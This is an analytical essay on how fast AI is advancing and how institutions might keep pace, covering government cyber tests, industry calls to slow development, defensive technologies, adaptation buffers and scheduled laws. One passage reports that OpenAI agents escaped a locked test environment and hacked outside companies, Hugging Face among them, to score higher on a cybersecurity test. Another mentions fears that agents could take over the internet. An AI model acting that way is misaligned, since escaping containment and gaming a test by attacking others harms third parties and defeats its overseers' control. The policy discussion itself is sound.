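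The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The simulated company had no security team, and AISI tested the models without the safeguards in OpenAI's public versions. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

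Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. Verizon's median of 43 days is more than 1,000 hours, so many organisations would have to completely change how they work. They may have some time because AI companies can restrict their strongest models. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the company's safeguards, and Lyptus found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra results during 2027.

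A head start of nearly six months is long enough to repair a flaw that takes 43 days to fix. It is too short for organisations that never fix most of their flaws, and for larger projects. For example, ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years.

Some of the harm has already happened. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. These attacks don't show how much AI contributed, since skilled hackers broke into government systems long before they had AI.

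### What can wait for better AI

People who expect superintelligence sometimes argue that the only problem that needs attention now is making sure AI does what people want. They reason that if this fails, AI will take control and the other problems will no longer matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligent AI can solve them better than people could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand today helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, but they would like a few people to study it.

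Some problems may arise before the AI that could solve them exists. A group could use fairly capable AI to seize a government, and would then control the superintelligence that might have stopped the takeover. Cybersecurity has a milder version of this problem, because AI can already find a way into a network but can't replace a hospital's old computers. Some solutions also take years to put in place, however good the AI is. Voters choose leaders for fixed terms, so a president elected before a rapid acceleration might still be in office when it ends.

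Two countries may agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows which will develop it first, but the winner will have little reason to share afterwards. Suppose each country values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so that a fifth of the resources is worth about 45 per cent as much as all of them. A guaranteed fifth is then better than a one-in-five chance of getting everything, which is worth only 20 per cent as much as having everything for certain. Under this assumption, a country that expects to win everything with probability p will accept any guaranteed share larger than p².

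The room for a deal shrinks towards nothing as one country becomes more certain to win. If the countries have equal chances of winning, each needs only 25 per cent of the total, which leaves half to bargain over. If one has a 90 per cent chance, it needs 81 per cent and the other needs 1 per cent, which leaves 18 per cent. At 99 per cent, only about 2 per cent is left.

An early agreement could still fail if both countries are overconfident. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand 64 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. The countries would also need a way to stop the winner from breaking its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, although they think AI might help.

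Sometimes it is best to agree early to postpone a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without broad international approval. Countries could then decide how to divide what lies there later, with the help of better AI advice. They would give up very little by agreeing today, because nobody can send the probes yet.

### Whether forecasts this uncertain can guide policy

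A sceptic can object that nobody knows enough about these problems to prepare for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that in 1925 even someone trying hard could not have foreseen many of the next century's major challenges, and that their own list may leave out most of the important technologies. AISI's experts misjudged how long their own test would last. A government that tries to prepare might also spend money on a threat that never appears, or draft rules that overlook the kind of AI about to matter most, as the European Commission did in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

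MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people buy home insurance before they see smoke. Preparation is worthwhile if

probability of the event × harm prevented > cost of preparing

Suppose $100 million of preparation would prevent a tenth of the damage from a $100 billion disaster. The preparation would save $10 billion if the disaster happened, so it is worth paying for if the chance of the disaster is above 1 per cent. Policymakers don't need a precise forecast to make that decision. If the preparation cost $5 billion, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent, and the sceptic's objection would be much stronger.

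The reply therefore works well for cheap measures and poorly for expensive ones. It also needs a limit, because people can imagine any number of unlikely disasters and no government can insure against all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer measures that would help with many problems, and want decision-makers to be ready to change plans. They also think rapid acceleration is more likely than not this century, so they aren't relying on a tiny probability.

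Uncertainty isn't always a reason to wait, either. AISI expected slower progress than occurred, so an organisation that had planned around its forecast would have had less time than it thought. Haigh's advice, which he acknowledged wasn't new, avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Organisations that keep tested backups and disconnect systems that don't need to be online will be safer even if AI stops improving.

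## Ways to keep change and adjustment in step

Tested backups are useful at any pace of progress, but they don't help courts or parliaments keep up with research. People can help them keep up by slowing general AI down, getting defences ready before the dangers arrive, or shortening the time society takes to adapt. In the second half of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies began to call for a slowdown.

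### Slowing general AI

Researchers in many fields rely on the same few AI models, so a limit on the companies that build them would slow change in all of those fields. Regulators wouldn't need to predict which inventions will cause trouble, something Collingridge thought they couldn't do.

Biologists have shown that researchers can agree to pause some of their work. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But the pause covered only a few kinds of experiment, and hardly anyone had money at stake, whereas AI companies have far more to lose.

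More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It didn't ask the companies to stop. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said it expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*.

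The signatories turned to the government because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. It also reports that the industry was alarmed that month after OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

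In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do enormous damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, though this was not a calculated estimate. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

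Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. The second step may need government help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

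### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new model, using it internally or releasing it, and accept outside audits and embedded evaluators. Authorities could stop the training or use of a model that fell short of the safety standard for its abilities. After a large advance, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.

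Such a wait slows progress more when AI can build its successors quickly. Suppose a model could build a better successor in 20 days. That would allow about 18 rounds of improvement a year. If each model first had to wait 75 days, a round would take 95 days, allowing fewer than 4 a year. With a 14-day wait, there would be almost 11 rounds. While AI still needs months and a lot of human help to build a successor, a wait has less effect, because people and older models can keep working in the meantime.

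Anthropic is trying out the 14-day version. It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January 2027. More than a hundred staff are moving to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens who already have. The real delay may be shorter, since smaller research projects continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Investors may welcome rules that a large company can meet more easily than a small one, although that doesn't make the rules wrong.

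OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested that companies measure how well a model predicts the next token and agree not to pass a certain score until safety monitoring catches up. He hasn't named a first limit. Reasoning methods can also make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay within the limit and still advance quickly.

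### What governments have agreed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, asks companies to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it doesn't limit the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump, who still favours rapid development, signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord isn't enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method.

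Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed the same month to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what will count as an incident and who will be on each side of the channel.

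When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither Xi's call nor the agreement commits either country to develop AI more slowly. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

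### China and medicine

Many Americans who oppose a slowdown fear that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work. Chinese developers train on American models' answers and copy methods that have already worked, so an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. A one-year American slowdown would more than use up the lead if Chinese companies kept their current pace, but the United States might stay ahead if they slowed down too. The article concludes that limits on computing power or research methods would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

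Others think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The dispute depends largely on how hard safety research is, which nobody can reliably estimate.

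Critics of a slowdown rightly stress that because general AI is used in so many fields, limiting it would slow down cancer researchers as well as hackers. Governments could restrict missile engines, by contrast, without affecting hospitals. Some patients would die waiting for treatments, though treatments may be delayed less than AI itself, because a drug that is already waiting for a clinical trial doesn't need a better model.

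Developers could also slow work on new models while making current ones more available. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move much of their computing power away from making models more capable, and that auditors verify how they use it. In their illustration, the share spent on making models more capable falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Drug researchers would wait longer for the next model but could use the current one far more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they don't think would be enough by itself.

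### Bringing defences forward

In 2002 Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce risk. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) distinguishes technologies that make another technology safer, defend against it, or replace it. Solar power can replace fossil fuels, and governments sped up its development. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a price for their electricity for 20 years, and the resulting demand helped manufacturers expand production enough to make panels cheap.

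Encryption shows both the promise of this approach and its limits. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. The US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, before anyone was known to have such a machine. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, by early December 2026 American security agencies and eight technology companies were urging everyone to switch quickly because of recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Researchers had finished the first standards in time, but many organisations had not yet adopted them.

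A general system makes it harder to favour defence because the same improvement can help both attackers and defenders. Even narrow systems can have this problem. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described changing a drug-design system to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A general model doesn't need even that change, because better reasoning about software helps people both repair flaws and exploit them. Safety research can also have more than one use. Training on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular products.

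Finding software flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, but repairing them helps only defenders. Money for installing repairs in hospitals and power companies therefore favours defence more clearly than money for better AI reasoning does. In the 2025 final of a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 aims to harden government and private systems, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

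Governments can also control a physical step that only some users need. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, without slowing work in fields that don't use DNA, such as mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the United States now has a national policy for such screening.

Developers can leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well as before on unrelated tasks and resisted about 300 million tokens of later training meant to restore the knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Removing so much biology text could also make a model less useful for some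 vaccine research.

Access rules can give defenders a head start. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff may use a new model for safety and security research once the company has confirmed it is safe to use internally, but they may not use it to develop a more capable successor. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to effectively take two of Anthropic's models off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen security before their return. But the government also refused to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling". Outsiders can't judge whether secret rules favour defenders or well-connected companies.

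### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to greet another tree. Slow institutions can still do a lot if they start early. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that stopping a capability from spreading gets harder as its cost falls, so governments should use the buffer to prepare.

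If the cost of building a model with a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a group with 1/b of the first developer's budget can afford to build one after

ln(b) / ln(g) years

Algorithms improve 2.55-fold a year and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, so g, the factor by which costs fall each year, is about 3.4. A group with a hundredth of the budget would then wait about 3.7 years to afford the same ability, or two years if costs fell tenfold a year. But this buffer ends as soon as anyone takes a shortcut, such as stealing the model or downloading an open one of equal ability. That is why the buffer in hacking is closer to six months.

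Defenders also lose part of the buffer if they don't know it has begun. A company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it, so early testing and reports to governments matter as much as the delay itself. Nobody is required to use the time well, and many organisations leave known flaws unfixed for longer than the buffer lasts.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) offers a framework for deciding how to adapt. It traces a danger from the use of an AI system to the first harm and then to its wider effects, and looks for ways to avoid, defend against or remedy it. To protect a power grid from attack, for example, a government could deter attackers with the threat of punishment, disconnect vital controls from the internet, and keep spare transformers to restore the supply. The framework helps officials notice gaps, such as when they have spent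 everything on prevention. Nobody has tested whether governments that use it adapt faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of resilience to restrictions on AI, because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and can fail all at once if a model leaks, while stronger defences help no matter who built the model.

### Laws that change on schedule

Legislators can save time by deciding in advance when a law should change. The 1987 treaty on CFCs required rich countries to halve production by the end of the century. It also required regular scientific reviews and let a large majority of members tighten the limits for everyone without a new treaty. In 1990 governments changed the goal to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. This is strong evidence that a law can keep up with new knowledge, though in this case the science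 consistently supported tighter limits and substitutes were available.

A trigger changes the rules when a measurement passes a set value. Under a 1970 US law, workers in a state can get extra weeks of unemployment benefit when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5 per cent and is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. A similar trigger could release money for retraining if AI displaced many workers. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that Acemoglu thinks 10 per cent job displacement within a decade is likely, despite his low forecast for productivity.

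Triggers fail when they measure the wrong thing. The US trigger for extra unemployment benefits compared the unemployment rate with the rates in the two previous years. After the 2008 recession, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so Congress had to let states compare it with a third earlier year to keep the benefits going. The EU AI Act's trigger is 10²⁵ operations in training, but if the computation needed for a given ability falls 2.55-fold a year, developers could reach the same ability after three years with 6 per cent as much computation.

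Review dates can fail too, if renewal becomes a habit. Several surveillance powers that Congress granted after the September 2001 attacks were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until 2020.

### AI in regulation, forecasting and peer review

AI could also help institutions do their ordinary work faster, and a few trials have tested this. In 2025 the UK government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures into themes, and reported that the results matched officials' own sorting almost exactly. Such a tool could save officials slow, repetitive reading, but ministers still had to decide what the rules should be.

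In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave forecasting questions to 991 people. Those who could consult a strong language model predicted about a quarter more accurately than those who had a weaker one. A version instructed to be overconfident also helped, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on the questions. Better forecasts could show a legislature which issues need attention first.

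The largest trial has been in peer review. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes a study of about 20,000 reviews at the 2025 ICLR conference, in which randomly selected reviews received AI feedback. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 per cent revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which usually preferred the revision. The reviews also got longer. The trial therefore supports using AI to improve reviews, but it doesn't show that AI will clear the backlog of papers.

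The models in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. But each of the three trials tested only one step in a longer process, and the other steps would still take as long as before. Regulators who all used the same model might also share its mistakes, and the model might come from a company they regulate.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | What it needs | How it fails |
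|---|---|---|
| Slowing general AI | Nearly all leading developers take part and can verify that the others do | One developer carries on, or nobody uses the extra time |
| Bringing defences forward | Some step that helps defenders more than attackers | The same advance helps both, or nobody installs the defence |
| Speeding up adjustment | Early warning, and institutions with the staff and authority to act | The buffer is too short, or one human step still sets the pace |

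A slowdown can collapse suddenly because each developer loses its reason to take part if a rival leaves. Defences and faster institutions usually fail more gradually. One hospital can repair its computers even if the next one doesn't, and a city can stock spare equipment without China's agreement. But these measures only address dangers that people have thought of, whereas a slowdown also gives people time to notice others.

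Modest versions of all three can together achieve what none does alone. Suppose again that a legislature faces 12 new issues a year and settles 5. Doubling its capacity to 10 still leaves a growing backlog, and so does slowing AI enough to cut new issues to 9. If it does both, it keeps up, and by the queue formula the average time from an issue arising to its being settled is one year. If better defences prevent one more issue a year, the average falls to six months.
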